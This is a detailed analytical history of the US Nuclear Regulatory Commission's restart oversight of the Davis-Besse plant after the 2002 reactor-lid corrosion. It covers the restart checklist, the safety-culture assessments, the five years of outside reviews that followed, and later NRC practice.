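The usual ratings had not revealed the corrosion. Myers (2003), the company's chief operating officer, noted in *Transmittal of Revision 6 of the Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* that the NRC had rated every area of the plant's performance green before the discovery. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, had found no significant weaknesses either. The NRC had a photograph from the 2000 refuelling shutdown that showed signs of the corrosion, and its inspector general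 found that officials had failed to act on it.

### Six commitments

On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter recording six commitments. The company agreed to:

1. keep the damaged parts needed to find the cause, and let the NRC comment on plans for examining them;
2. determine the root cause and promptly discuss it with the NRC;
3. look for similar damage throughout the reactor's cooling system and deal with it;
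4. obtain the NRC's approval before repairing or modifying the lid, and before changing the core or the systems that control the reaction;
5. meet with the NRC to obtain approval for restart, and explain the cause, the extent of the damage and the corrections;
6. submit within 15 days a plan and schedule for assessing how dangerous the damage had been.

In May the NRC revised the letter to allow a replacement lid, which had to meet the agency's rules and industry standards. The company bought an unused one from Midland, a cancelled plant in Michigan.

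None of the six commitments explicitly concerned management. The company had to explain how it would prevent a recurrence, but it could have proposed mostly better inspections of the lid. The panel's checklist made the organization a separate condition for restart.

### Manual Chapter 0350

The NRC first issued its restart guidelines in March 1990. According to Taylor, the General Accounting Office had examined the Peach Bottom restart and found the NRC's actions reasonable, but said the agency needed criteria to treat later plants consistently. NRC staff used the guidelines at Millstone. A later edition, *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001), governed Davis-Besse.

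That edition set three conditions for using the procedure. The plant had to be shut down, a confirmatory action letter or order had to be in force, and the plant's performance had to fall in one of the two worst columns of the *action matrix*. The matrix is a table that sets the NRC's response according to a plant's inspection findings and performance figures. If a plant met all three, NRC managers considered how long it would stay shut and how much the licensee still had to discover about its own problems. They had more reason to set up a panel if the licensee understood those problems poorly.

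Davis-Besse was an awkward fit for the third condition because the NRC started the process on 29 April 2002, when the plant's record was still green and more than a year before the agency settled on the red grade. In 2005 the NRC revised the entry conditions to cover a significant operational event, as the Davis-Besse lessons-learned task force had recommended.

The NRC appointed eight of its own staff to the panel. John Grobe, a manager in the Midwest regional office, was chairman, and William Dean from headquarters was vice chairman. The others included the plant's senior resident inspector, a risk analyst and the headquarters project manager.

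While a panel oversees a plant, the NRC suspends routine oversight there. The panel chooses the inspections and uses the action matrix only as a guide. This makes sense because several of the usual measures count mishaps during operation, so a shut-down reactor could score well on them even if its management had not improved.

The panel recommends a restart when it is satisfied, but the regional administrator normally makes the decision after consulting senior officials at headquarters. The Commission may also have to approve the restart if an earlier order is involved. The panel stays in place for at least one quarter after restart.

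The current edition is the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition Due to Significant Performance* (2023). According to the NRC (2026), it was still in force in August 2026, and by then the agency had a separate chapter for reactors returning from permanent retirement.

| | At Millstone | March 2001 edition | October 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for special oversight | A significant event, a complex equipment problem or a serious management failure | Performance in one of the two worst columns of the action matrix | The same, or a significant operational event |
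| Who approves restart | The Commission, because the plant was in Category 3 | Normally the regional administrator, after consultation | Normally the regional administrator, with the agreement of two senior officials |
| Routine oversight | Routine inspections continued alongside the restart plan | Suspended; the panel chooses inspections | Routine inspections and performance figures continue where practical |
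| Outside evaluation of culture | A separate NRC order required outside oversight of how the company treated employees' concerns | Not required | The panel assesses a third-party evaluation obtained by the licensee, and the NRC does its own if necessary |
| End of special oversight | The Commission moved Unit 3 to Category 2 when it authorized restart | At least one quarter after restart; no further test except a documented decision | Usually one or two quarters after restart, once the plant meets criteria written for it |

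The 2023 edition also requires a document that explains why each item is on the restart checklist and what the NRC needs to see before closing it. This makes it harder for a panel to lower its standard late in a long shutdown, but the panel still writes the criteria and can change them.

### Seven headings, 31 items

The panel issued its checklist on 16 August 2002 and revised it three times. The final version had 31 items:

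| Heading | Items | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Root causes | 2 | The corrosion; the failures of the organization and its staff |
| 2. Structures, systems and components | 6 | The new lid; the containment building; equipment inside and outside it; the emergency sump; the high-pressure injection pumps |
| 3. Programs | 9 | Corrective action; boric acid; leak monitoring; audits; radiation protection; the accuracy of records and reports to the NRC, among others |
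| 4. Organization and human performance | 2 | The plan for correcting the organization; whether it had worked |
| 5. Readiness for restart | 4 | The company's restart plan; systems; operators; tests |
| 6. Licensing | 7 | Six matters concerning the Midland lid; one concerning pump tests |
| 7. Confirmatory action letter | 1 | The six commitments, including a public meeting on readiness |

The number of closed items was a poor measure of progress. Seven items covered licensing, most of them about the documents for one piece of equipment, and two covered the organization. The panel came to judge safety culture under one of those two, item 4.b, which covered the effectiveness of the company's management reforms.

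The revisions show how far the trouble extended beyond the lid. In October 2002 the panel added radiation protection and the emergency sump, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Oversight Panel Restart Checklist, Revision 1* (2002). After a large leak, water collects in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, and pumps send it back to cool the reactor. The company had not fixed problems with the coatings inside the building, which could come loose and block the sump, and the NRC graded that failure yellow.

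In January 2003 the panel expanded its checklist to cover the accuracy of the company's records and its reports to the NRC. It judged, for example, that the company's answer to a 1998 NRC letter about clogged sumps was incomplete and inaccurate. The addition was important because the NRC relies heavily on licensees' records.

### From finding to closure

The high-pressure injection pumps, item 2.e, show how the panel handled a hardware problem. The pumps force water into the reactor, and water drawn from the sump may carry debris. Some of the water also flows through narrow tubing to cool and lubricate the pumps' bearings. The company realized that debris small enough to pass through the sump's strainer could block this tubing.

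The panel logged the problem in March 2003 and added it to the checklist in July. The company modified the pumps and tested the changes on a mock-up. NRC engineers checked whether the mock-up was a valid substitute for the real pumps and whether the tests represented accident conditions. In December the panel also raised a question about a device for separating particles from the water, which it resolved in January.

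On 11 February 2004 headquarters staff accepted the modification and the tests. Inspectors separately reviewed whether the pumps could run safely at very low flow, relying on a test of one pump. The NRC closed the item when it approved restart. The evidence was fairly strong because engineers could define the failure in advance and test for it.

Item 3.a, the corrective action program, had no equivalent test. The company rebuilt the program after finding that it had contributed to the corrosion, and the NRC reviewed the new version in two inspections. Another team then examined how well it worked in practice. The team could use real cases because a 2002 inspection had found numerous design problems, which the company had entered into the program to be fixed.

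The team still found deficiencies in how the company had resolved design problems and in its engineering analyses. NRC staff discussed them with the company at two public meetings in November and December 2003, and the company promised further improvements during its next operating cycle. The NRC then closed the item because the program was acceptable for restart.

Closing an item therefore did not always mean that the company had solved the problem. This is reasonable for a program that will never be free of mistakes, but there was no published measure of "acceptable". The agency ordered yearly outside assessments after restart, covering corrective action among other subjects, which suggests that its confidence was limited.

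For seven of the 31 items, the approval letter relied partly on inspection reports that the NRC had not yet issued. These seven included the items on corrective action, operators and the organization. The letter summarized the results, but outsiders could not read the full evidence before the decision.

### Logging concerns and meeting the public

The checklist was too short to hold every concern, so the panel kept a second list. The final version of that list, the NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), was 47 pages long. Each row recorded who had raised a concern and when, any checklist item it affected, who would deal with it, and where its closure was documented.

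Anyone could add to the checklist by writing to the agency. One correspondent asked whether painters had used rollers as well as brushes inside the containment building, and the panel decided not to pursue the matter. A much more serious question came from David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had also criticized the Millstone restart. He asked whether the emergency cooling system could have prevented core damage with the sump in the condition the company had found it. The panel dealt with this in its review of the sump's risk.

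NRC staff used the list too. On 9 February 2004, a month before the approval, technical staff at headquarters questioned the company's explanation for boric acid on nozzles at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The company thought the acid had run down when workers cleaned the lid, although no clear tracks led to some of the deposits. It also pointed to the age of the deposits and to a pressure test in which a sensitive humidity detector had found no leak. The panel closed the concern two weeks later, but the NRC required another inspection of the bottom of the vessel during a planned shutdown partway through the next cycle.

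The matrix made it harder for the panel to forget an awkward question, but it was less useful for questions about the NRC itself, which a panel set up to judge the company was badly placed to answer. Lochbaum argued that the agency had let Davis-Besse delay its inspection even though the plant met only one of five criteria for such a decision. The panel logged the complaint but did not link it to any checklist item, and closed it in December 2002.

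The NRC (2004) reports that by February 2004 it had held more than 70 public meetings and received several thousand letters and emails. The NRC's *IMC 0350 Restart Oversight Panel Public Meeting* (2002) describes the usual order, in which the panel first discussed progress with the company and then answered the public's questions. On some later dates the panel held two separate meetings.

Local people could therefore watch the company account for its actions every month, though they could not always see the documents. Paul Blanch, an engineer who specialized in safety-conscious work environments, said he asked in 2003 for the plan to reform the plant's safety culture and was refused. He received it only after the NRC had announced its decision.

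### Two readiness inspections

On 23 November 2003 the company told the NRC that its plant, programs and people were ready, apart from a few well-defined jobs. The NRC scheduled a restart meeting for 18 December and sent a team to watch the operators at work.

The meeting did not take place as planned. Equipment and operating problems emerged, and both the readiness team and the inspectors examining management raised further issues. The company's own reviews had missed several deficiencies in how operators worked, before this inspection and before a test at normal operating pressure that September. The NRC treated the premature request as more evidence that the company could not assess itself reliably.

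In January 2004 the company made corrections and changed some managers. The readiness team returned from 2 to 6 February, this time to watch complex control-room work around the clock, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse IMC 0350 Panel Process Plan* (2004). The team found no significant new problems and concluded that the company had resolved the earlier ones. The company made its case for restart at a public meeting on 12 February.

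The first inspection is the best evidence that the panel's process was more than a formality, because it helped stop a restart that the company had formally requested. The second is harder to interpret because the operators knew what had gone wrong in December and that inspectors were watching. Five good days showed that they could meet the required standard, but were weak evidence that they would keep meeting it. This was one reason the NRC planned to observe the restart continuously.

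James Caldwell, by then the regional administrator, signed the approval on 8 March 2004. The shutdown had lasted just over two years and cost FirstEnergy more than $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity.

### Without an outside verifier

At Millstone, Sargent & Lundy and Parsons had tested the company's engineering, and Little Harbor had tested how it treated employees. The Davis-Besse panel's process plan lists more than 20 special inspections by NRC teams, covering subjects from corrosion to management.

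The company brought in outsiders, but they worked for management. Outside experts made up most of its Engineering Assessment Board, which checked selected technical reviews. Its Restart Overview Panel was less clearly independent, since Myers described it in one passage of the return-to-service plan as including independent industry experts and in another as consisting of the company's executives.

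Because no company chose or paid the NRC inspectors, relying on them avoided the main objection to the verifiers at Millstone. But it also removed a layer of checking, since nobody outside the NRC and the company systematically looked for what either had missed at Davis-Besse. At Millstone, the NRC could compare its findings with those of the contractors.

This mattered more because the NRC had an interest in the result, having overlooked the corrosion and allowed the inspection to wait. Five of the panel's eight members came from the regional office that oversaw the plant or from that office's inspectors at the site. J. E. Dyer, who set up the panel as regional administrator, had become head of the reactor office at headquarters by the time of the approval. The agency's inspector general and its lessons-learned task force examined the NRC's failures, but not whether Davis-Besse was ready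 to restart. The panel added points from the task force's report to its matrix.

The final decision was also less public than at Millstone, where critics had addressed the commissioners before the commission voted. The Davis-Besse shutdown rested on a confirmatory action letter, so the regional administrator could approve the restart without a commission vote. NRC staff briefed the commissioners but concluded in December 2003 that they did not need to send them a formal paper first. This left the decision to officials who knew the plant well, but it meant there was no second review by people who had not spent two years working towards a restart.

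### Restarting during a criminal investigation

When Caldwell signed the approval, federal prosecutors and the NRC's Office of Investigations were still examining possible wrongdoing, and a grand jury was considering how the company had handled the corrosion. In the story Electricity Forum carried, Blanch pointed out that the NRC had once promised not to allow a restart before the criminal issues were resolved. He thought the plant should clearly stay shut if anyone working there might still face charges.

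Jan Strasma, an NRC spokesman, replied that the agency saw "no immediate safety issues that warrant agency action". According to the approval letter, NRC managers had received regular briefings on the investigation, and staff had reviewed its results and found no need for immediate enforcement. The agency had also assigned a manager to watch for any safety problem that emerged.

The NRC had good reason to decide on restart separately from any prosecution. Prosecutors must prove what particular people did, which can take years, whereas the NRC had to judge how the plant would run in future. The company had replaced much of its management, and the panel had checked the accuracy of the company's reports to the NRC without waiting for a verdict.

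But Strasma's reply did not explain why the NRC had dropped its earlier promise. It also did not address Blanch's practical concern that someone who had misled the NRC might still be working at the plant. The agency could have addressed this without keeping the reactor shut, by confirming that nobody under investigation held a job important to safety. Because the investigators' findings were confidential, the public had to trust the NRC's statement that they contained nothing urgent.

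## How safety culture was judged at Davis-Besse, and what followed

Under item 4.b of the Davis-Besse checklist, the panel had to decide whether the company's management reforms had worked. That required judging safety culture, though no NRC regulation required a licensee to have a good one. Inspectors had a procedure for reviewing employee concerns programs and some suggested questions about whether workers felt free to speak. The NRC (2004) acknowledged, in the report of its last full inspection of management before restart, that inspectors had no guidelines of their own for everything else. They borrowed from general policy statements and from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises countries on nuclear safety.

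The legal basis for the NRC's safety culture inspections was Criterion XVI, which requires licensees to find the cause of a significant problem and prevent it from recurring. The company had classed the corrosion as a significant problem and blamed its own managers, so it had to correct the management as well as the reactor lid. The NRC therefore didn't need a specific rule on safety culture to inspect it, but still had to decide how much correction was enough.

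### Seven studies of one failure

The NRC inspected management in three phases, covering the company's account of the causes, its corrections, and whether they were working. In February 2003 the agency found the first account too narrow because the company had not looked broadly enough at its engineers and corporate staff, and had not combined its studies to look for causes common to several departments.

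The company eventually produced seven studies, covering the missed corrosion, quality assurance, the control room's role in keeping other departments focused on safety, engineering, the company's nuclear review board, corporate management, and the combined significance of the causes. The NRC accepted all seven in July 2003. By then the company had explained its failure well enough to plan reforms, but it still had to show that people were behaving differently.

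### The company's colour ratings

Before each major step towards restart, the company rated its safety culture with a tool it had written itself. The tool covered three areas: policy, plant management and individuals. Each area had five to seven criteria, and each criterion had up to 17 attributes, which managers rated red, yellow, white or green. The managers of 21 departments rated their own departments, then met for two to four days to agree on ratings for the whole site.

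NRC inspectors asked how the managers combined so many ratings into one, and the company responded with a simple average. If red counts as 1 and green as 4, a criterion with nine green attributes and one red averages 3.7, which looks almost perfect even if the red attribute is workers' fear of retaliation. The inspectors warned that averaging could have led to a wrong recommendation to restart, and the company replaced the average with a written judgement at each level.

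The inspectors also questioned the yellow rating, which meant that a weakness needed prompt attention but did not prevent restart. Some of the company's descriptions of yellow seemed too lenient for that definition. The company rewrote many of them, and the inspectors considered the others case by case and found nothing that should stop the restart.

The tool had no direct input from ordinary staff. Managers were supposed to draw on informal surveys by supervisors, but only 26% of the workers the NRC asked had taken part in one. The inspectors therefore accepted the tool only together with separate staff surveys by the quality assurance department and the employee concerns program. They were more impressed by the meetings, where managers from different departments challenged one another's ratings.

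### The outside evaluation of April 2003

The company had also promised an outside evaluation. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) reports on a visit by four consultants that February. Their method came from research that the NRC had supported and published in 1991. Canada's nuclear regulator had since adapted it, and researchers had used it at two Spanish plants.

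The consultants looked for five characteristics. Safety should be a recognized value, people should know who is accountable for it, and it should be part of every activity. The organization should also have a process for leading on safety, and should learn from experience. Because nobody can observe a shared belief directly, the consultants used several kinds of evidence:

| Method | What the consultants did |
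|---|---|
| Documents | Read plans, organization charts and earlier studies, and chose 11 kinds of behaviour to examine |
| Interviews | Interviewed 88 people for about an hour each |
| Rating scales | Asked each interviewee to rate four of the 11 behaviours, which gave about 330 ratings |
| Observation | Watched more than 50 meetings, shift handovers and other activities, using checklists |
| Survey | Received answers from 661 of the 830 permanent employees, or 79.6% |

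They concluded that the five characteristics were "not yet clearly evident". This was a poor result after almost a year of reform, although many individual answers were encouraging. Employees as a whole believed the organization valued attention to safety, and most said raising a problem had never been difficult. Getting problems resolved was harder. The schedule left out the work needed to deal with more than 1,400 problem reports.

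Managers thought the organization placed a higher value on safety than their staff thought it did. The consultants had not usually seen this gap at other nuclear plants that had used the same survey. Many employees said they still heard mixed messages about production, such as pressure to tighten and test a valve when they would have preferred to repack it.

Observers found that junior staff seldom volunteered information or questioned a decision in meetings with senior managers, and that people talked more freely when those managers were absent. A questionnaire could easily have missed this, because a worker who kept quiet in front of the boss could still honestly say that nobody had punished him for raising a concern.

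Many people, including top executives, also confused safety culture with a safety-conscious work environment. A company that makes this mistake may stop its reforms once people feel free to complain.

Two other findings became important later in the year. Some employees had worked six 12-hour days or seven 10-hour days a week for six months or more. Senior managers believed they could change behaviour only by acting rapidly, continuously and unexpectedly. The consultants warned that this approach made people less willing to speak to their superiors or take responsibility for problems.

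### How far the evaluation could be trusted

The company chose whom the consultants interviewed. NRC inspectors called this a missed opportunity to make the evaluation more independent, but they did not think it had distorted the findings, because the different methods gave consistent results. Eight of the 96 interviews the consultants requested did not take place, and six of those would have been with people in operations, the department that runs the reactor.

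The survey had a good response rate, but 169 of the 830 employees did not answer. If 10% of those who answered, or 66 people, had been afraid to raise a concern, the share among all employees could have been between 8% and 28%, depending on how many of the others were afraid. The survey also covered only permanent employees, although contractors often did the more hazardous jobs.

If one method disagreed with the others, the consultants' rule was to exclude its data from the combined results and analyse it separately. This protects the results from an anomalous measurement, but a disagreement can be the most useful finding, as when people answer a questionnaire positively but stay silent in meetings. Neither the consultants nor the NRC found any data that the rule would have excluded.

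The NRC also compared the consultants' draft of 20 March with the final version of 14 April. The main changes were a revised layout and a new section on areas for improvement. The conclusions were virtually the same, so the NRC could rule out that the company had softened them between the two versions. At Diablo Canyon, investigators had left the comparison of drafts for later.

### What the NRC checked for itself

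Geoffrey Wright, an engineer from the NRC's regional office, led the third phase of the inspection. His team included specialists in human behaviour at work and two consultants with experience of Millstone. John Beck had led Little Harbor's oversight team there, and Michael Brothers was a former Millstone vice president who had been subject to that oversight.

The team examined the methods that the company and its consultants had used to assess safety culture, and tested their findings with interviews. It did not attempt its own assessment. It interviewed 39 randomly chosen workers from all departments, as well as 20 supervisors and managers. This was a stronger check than the NRC had made of Little Harbor's interviews at Millstone. But the team held its interviews in May 2003, ten months before the restart.

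Its findings broadly matched those of the consultants. When asked directly, 95% of the workers said they felt no pressure to give favourable answers so that the plant could restart. But when the interviewers asked for details, 36% of those who replied admitted to some pressure or said they had overheard comments about it. Workers complained most strongly about constant changes of management, which 93% said had affected their work. Most of those who elaborated said the effects were bad.

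The company's own ratings also agreed with the consultants' findings, but the company had based its tool partly on the consultants' method, so both could have missed the same problems.

The employee concerns program's case files showed, as percentages could not, that nobody had considered what similar complaints meant together. The program received more than ten separate complaints that workers were being discouraged from writing problem reports. Investigators looked at each one alone and found it unsubstantiated. They handled several complaints about fear within one contractor's workforce the same way.

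The company had also set up a management committee, much like the review board at Millstone, to check that disciplinary action was not retaliation. However, the committee did not review disciplinary action by contractors, and it did not routinely consider reassignments or the withdrawal of someone's qualifications, either of which could frighten colleagues as much as a formal reprimand.

The team still judged the concerns program a significant improvement and thought its investigations now matched the best in the industry. It credited much of that progress to experienced contractors, all of whom the company had since released. The program's manager, who had limited experience, had also taken on the same job at two more plants.

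### The survey of November 2003

In November 2003 the employee concerns program repeated a survey it had given in March. Operations, plant engineering, quality assurance and, to a lesser extent, maintenance were more negative than they had been in March about whether people could speak freely, whether problem reports did any good, and whether management put production ahead of safety. About 17% of employees thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues.

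That last result was especially troubling because the company had blamed the corrosion on managers who put production first. The company had also just told the NRC that the plant and its people were ready to restart.

Wright's team pointed to managers who had acted without considering the effect on their staff. These managers had reorganized the operators' shifts after a test of the plant at normal operating pressure, had not foreseen the effects of months of long hours, and had made some harmful remarks. All the managers had received training in maintaining a safety-conscious work environment, but the team found that some did not fully understand or accept it.

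Outside consultants had warned the company about long hours and abrupt management seven months earlier, so none of this should have been a surprise. By 19 December the company had not entered the November findings into its corrective action program, and the NRC team had to raise the matter, as it had earlier with the consultants' findings. The company would routinely have entered a leaking valve into the program and made someone responsible for fixing it.

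The survey showed that the company's monitoring could detect a decline and that employees were willing to report one while restart was close. If everyone had given favourable answers to get the plant running, the results would probably have improved.

### Why the panel closed item 4.b

On 19 December Wright's team told the company it could not recommend closing item 4.b. In February the panel was still waiting for an explanation of the survey results. Grobe (2004), in *Minutes of Internal Meeting of the Davis-Besse Oversight Panel*, recorded that on 18 February the panel asked Wright to follow up on how well the company's response to the survey was working. At the same meeting, the panel considered an allegation about overtime and tired workers and decided it raised no issue that should prevent restart.

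On 27 February Grobe wrote to the company that the NRC was still "unable to close restart checklist item 4.b". Ten days later, the agency closed it and approved the restart. It said the company had analysed the causes properly, chosen appropriate corrections, and made them effective enough to give reasonable assurance that the conditions behind the corrosion would not recur. The company planned further improvements, and the inspectors had found nothing that should prevent restart.

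This was a narrower test than whether Davis-Besse had a good safety culture, and the decision was defensible by that test. The company had replaced many managers, rebuilt its program for controlling boric acid and promised more inspections of the reactor. Workers might still report safety problems such as leaks even if they were angry about overtime. The NRC had also found a clear improvement over the whole shutdown, despite the decline between March and November.

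But the decline partly concerned production pressure, one of the main causes of the corrosion, and the NRC did not mention the survey in its stated reasons for closing the item. The agency had not yet issued its follow-up inspection report, so the public could not tell what Wright's team had learned since December or how the company had answered the employees who thought it put production first.

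### Could the NRC assess safety culture at all?

Two months after the NRC approved the restart, the General Accounting Office (GAO) published *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The report examined why the NRC had missed the corrosion and whether the agency could prevent a similar failure elsewhere, but it did not examine the decision to restart Davis-Besse. GAO concluded that the NRC had no adequate way to notice when a licensee's safety culture was getting worse.

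GAO traced this to a decision the Commission made in 1998. NRC staff had been considering ways to assess management, including safety culture. The options ranged from targeted inspections of managers' performance to direct evaluation of their competence. The Commission chose instead to inspect how well the plant performed and infer the quality of management from the results. It also stopped funding a systematic method for doing so, although GAO had recommended in 1997 that the NRC require inspections to assess management.

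This approach is weak because results can stay good while an organization deteriorates, as Davis-Besse's green ratings did before the corrosion was discovered. GAO noted that regulators in Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom assessed safety culture or reviewed their licensees' assessments.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of nuclear experts, had also urged the agency to revisit safety culture. In October 2003, NRC officials described possible indicators to the committee's subcommittee on human performance. These included how often the same problem recurred, how quickly the licensee corrected problems, and how many temporary modifications it left in place. Members wanted the NRC to test such indicators, but GAO reported that the agency had not responded by March 2004.

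The NRC (2004) rejected GAO's recommendation in a letter of 5 May. It called direct evaluations of safety culture too subjective for routine use, and argued that a regulator should not manage the companies it regulates. It already had indirect evidence from employees' allegations, reviews of concerns programs, enforcement against retaliation, and inspections of how licensees found and fixed problems. It said these inspections were meant to give early warning.

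A regulator can report that workers are afraid to speak without telling the company whom to promote. The NRC had just taken this approach at Davis-Besse, where its inspectors judged the company's methods and left the company to choose the remedies. The concern about managing licensees is still reasonable, because if the NRC told a company how to organize its departments, it would share responsibility for the result and find it harder to criticize later.

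The objection about subjectivity is also partly true, because the consultants relied heavily on employees' opinions of their employer. Yet the NRC had helped to develop their method, and its inspectors had praised the method's technical basis just over two months before the letter to GAO. The agency's position was consistent only because it accepted such methods for judging safety culture after a serious failure and objected only to using them routinely to look for problems.

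The indirect evidence was also poorly suited to Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) later named it, with Millstone, as a plant where a chilled work environment had led to severe safety problems. That describes Millstone well, but in the 2003 evaluation most Davis-Besse employees said they had always been able to raise problems and that the difficulty was getting them fixed. An agency that looked mainly for allegations and retaliation could easily have missed a plant where people raised problems but managers did too little about them.

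### Five years of outside assessments

The order issued with the restart approval addressed part of the uncertainty left by item 4.b. It required outside organizations to assess operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture every year for five years. The company had already planned outside assessments of its culture for 2004 and 2006, but had not formally committed to a date, a firm or a scope.

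The NRC based the order on the company's repeated failure to find its own problems in operations, safety culture, corrective action and engineering calculations. The company agreed to the order and gave up its right to a hearing.

The company had to tell the NRC at least 90 days before each assessment who would do it, their qualifications and what they would cover. Within 45 days after each assessment ended, it had to send the NRC the results and a plan for dealing with any problems. These safeguards were weaker than those at Millstone, because the order did not require the NRC to approve the firms or the firms to send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. The company could therefore have discussed a draft with its assessors before the NRC saw anything, as PG&E had done at Diablo Canyon.

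In return, the NRC got repeated measurements, which Little Harbor had provided for less than two years at Millstone. A single assessment can take place when a company is at its best because its managers are desperate to restart the reactor. Five annual assessments also cover the later period, when the reactor is earning money and attention has moved elsewhere.

The first two checks, an employee survey in October 2004 and the outside assessment that followed, found that safety culture still had deficiencies. According to its action plan, the company brought in an independent team to discuss the survey with employees from every level, and let a cross-section of staff hear the outside assessors present their findings in person. The NRC (2005) then sent inspectors to check whether the company's corrections were working.

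The 2005 survey and assessment again found deficiencies, and the NRC (2006) completed another special inspection in August 2006. Two years of such findings show that the panel had closed item 4.b with much of the work unfinished. They do not prove that the culture had failed to improve, because good assessors will find something to criticize at almost any plant.

Results in the other areas were mixed. The 2004 engineering assessment identified areas for improvement, and the company drew up plans to address them. The 2005 operations assessment, conducted over two weeks in June, found no problem serious enough to count as an area for improvement. This was a marked change from late 2003, when weaknesses in operations helped delay the restart.

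FENOC, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, changed assessors over time. It used SYNERGY, a consulting firm, for the 2006 review of safety culture, according to its *Submittal of the 2006 Organizational Safety Culture, including Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2007). A new firm may notice things that the previous one missed, but a change of method makes it harder to tell whether scores have moved because the plant has changed. NRC inspectors had warned in 2004 that the 2003 evaluation could serve as a baseline only if later assessors used comparable methods.

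The fourth culture assessment, in 2007, also examined how well the company had dealt with the weaknesses the 2006 review found. This is a good use of repeated assessments because it tests whether managers act on what they hear, and their failure to do so had been the larger problem at Davis-Besse from the start.

The NRC concluded in September 2009 that the company had met the order's conditions, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. By then the agency had reviewed 20 outside assessments, consistent with one on each of four subjects every year for five years. It had also checked the assessors' credentials and watched for new signs of weakness in safety culture.

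On 19 May 2005 the NRC told the company that it intended to close the special panel, and Davis-Besse returned to ordinary oversight on 1 July (NRC 2005). The panel had stayed in place for almost 16 months after approving the restart, although its procedure required only three. The yearly assessments continued for another four years.

### Penalties, a disputed report and new cracks

In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million for violations related to the corrosion, the largest civil penalty it had ever proposed. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department that deferred prosecution. The company accepted that the government could prove FENOC employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001, when the company was seeking to delay its inspection.

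Both penalties concerned conduct before the shutdown, so they are poor evidence of whether the reforms worked. But they confirm that the NRC was right to add the accuracy of the company's reports to the restart checklist.

A dispute in 2007 was a better test of the reforms because it arose three years after the restart. FirstEnergy was claiming insurance money for the damage to the lid, supported by a report from the consulting firm Exponent. Exponent argued that the corrosion had developed much faster than the company had told the NRC in 2002. If so, managers would have had less time to notice the cavity, and the management failure that the restart had been meant to correct would look less serious.

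In May 2007 the NRC issued a demand for information requiring FirstEnergy to explain how the new report fitted with its earlier account. The company said it stood by its original findings about the causes. The dispute ended in August with another NRC order, which covered FirstEnergy's Perry and Beaver Valley plants as well as Davis-Besse. Among other things, the order required training to help employees recognize information the NRC would need.

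The NRC had spent two years checking whether FirstEnergy would be open with it, and now had to compel the company to explain an important report about the same event. FirstEnergy may have had good legal reasons to commission the report, and an insurance dispute is less serious than a leaking reactor. The yearly assessments were still under way, but none of their four subjects directly covered how the parent company dealt with its regulator and its insurer.

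In March 2010, six months after the NRC concluded that the order's conditions had been met, workers inspecting the reactor during a refuelling shutdown found cracks in the nozzles of the replacement lid from Midland. The company repaired 24 of the 69 nozzles and agreed to install another new lid in 2011, years earlier than planned.

The Midland lid's nozzles were made of the same type of alloy as those on the old one, so the cracks reflect the choice of lid more than safety culture. They appeared after only six years of use, sooner than the company had expected, but this time workers found them before leaking acid could cause damage on the scale of 2002.

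## Culture assessment as a standing tool, and the evidence that it works, 2005 to 2026

The NRC had learned at Davis-Besse how to examine a company's safety culture after a serious failure, but GAO wanted it to identify companies with weak safety cultures sooner. In August 2004, three months after GAO's report, the Commission chose among 11 proposals from its staff. It refused to write a regulation on safety culture or to make culture a subject of routine inspection. It also told staff not to survey licensees' employees, but to rely on inspectors' observations and other information the agency already had. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) describes this history and an NRC team's study of how well the resulting system worked from 2007 to 2021.

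### What inspectors began to record

Under the system announced in July 2006, an inspector who found a more-than-minor fault also had to record the weakness that contributed most to it. The NRC calls these weaknesses *cross-cutting aspects* because the same one can cause trouble in many parts of a plant. The list grew to 23 aspects: 14 in human performance, six in finding and fixing problems, and three in the safety-conscious work environment. If four findings in a year shared an aspect, and the regional office doubted that the company could deal with it, the NRC told the company it had a *substantive cross-cutting issue*.

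Inspectors using this method judge people by what they did, so a company cannot improve its result by coaching staff for a survey. But they can detect a bad culture only after it has produced a fault that they notice. The method is especially poor at detecting fear of speaking up. In 15 years, inspectors attributed findings to the work environment only three times, at Peach Bottom in 2007, Watts Bar in 2016 and Wolf Creek in 2017. The NRC still depended on workers' allegations to learn about that fear.

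As a plant's record worsened, the checks on its culture became more direct. The NRC sorts plants into the columns of its action matrix, and the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, in its 2023 edition, set out these steps:

| Column | What put a plant there | How the NRC dealt with culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Inspectors recorded the weakness behind each finding |
| 2 | One or two white results in the same broad area | Inspectors checked that the company had considered culture as a cause |
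| 3 | Three white results or one yellow | The NRC could ask for an independent assessment if the company had missed a cultural cause |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persisted | The company was expected to obtain a third-party assessment, and the NRC assessed culture too |
| 5 | The NRC no longer trusted the company to operate safely and ordered a shutdown | As in Column 4 |

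Under the manual, staff from another of the company's plants may carry out an "independent" assessment, but a "third-party" team cannot include anyone from the company.

Inspection Procedure 95003 governs the work in Column 4. NRC inspectors evaluate the third party's assessment, then plan and carry out their own, adjusting its depth to the case. They observe behavior, conduct interviews and hold focus groups, much as the consultants did at Davis-Besse. If they are satisfied with the third party's methods and work, and with the company's analysis of the causes, they may use those results instead of repeating the assessment.

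NRC inspectors can find weaknesses that an earlier assessment missed. Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, was only in Column 3, but its owner had obtained a third-party assessment before the NRC's team arrived in 2021. The inspectors still found that the company had overlooked weaknesses in training and in how it learned from events elsewhere. At Arkansas Nuclear One, which was in Column 4, the NRC team's concerns led the company to analyse its cultural weaknesses collectively. The company concluded that managers had not given safety culture enough explicit attention.

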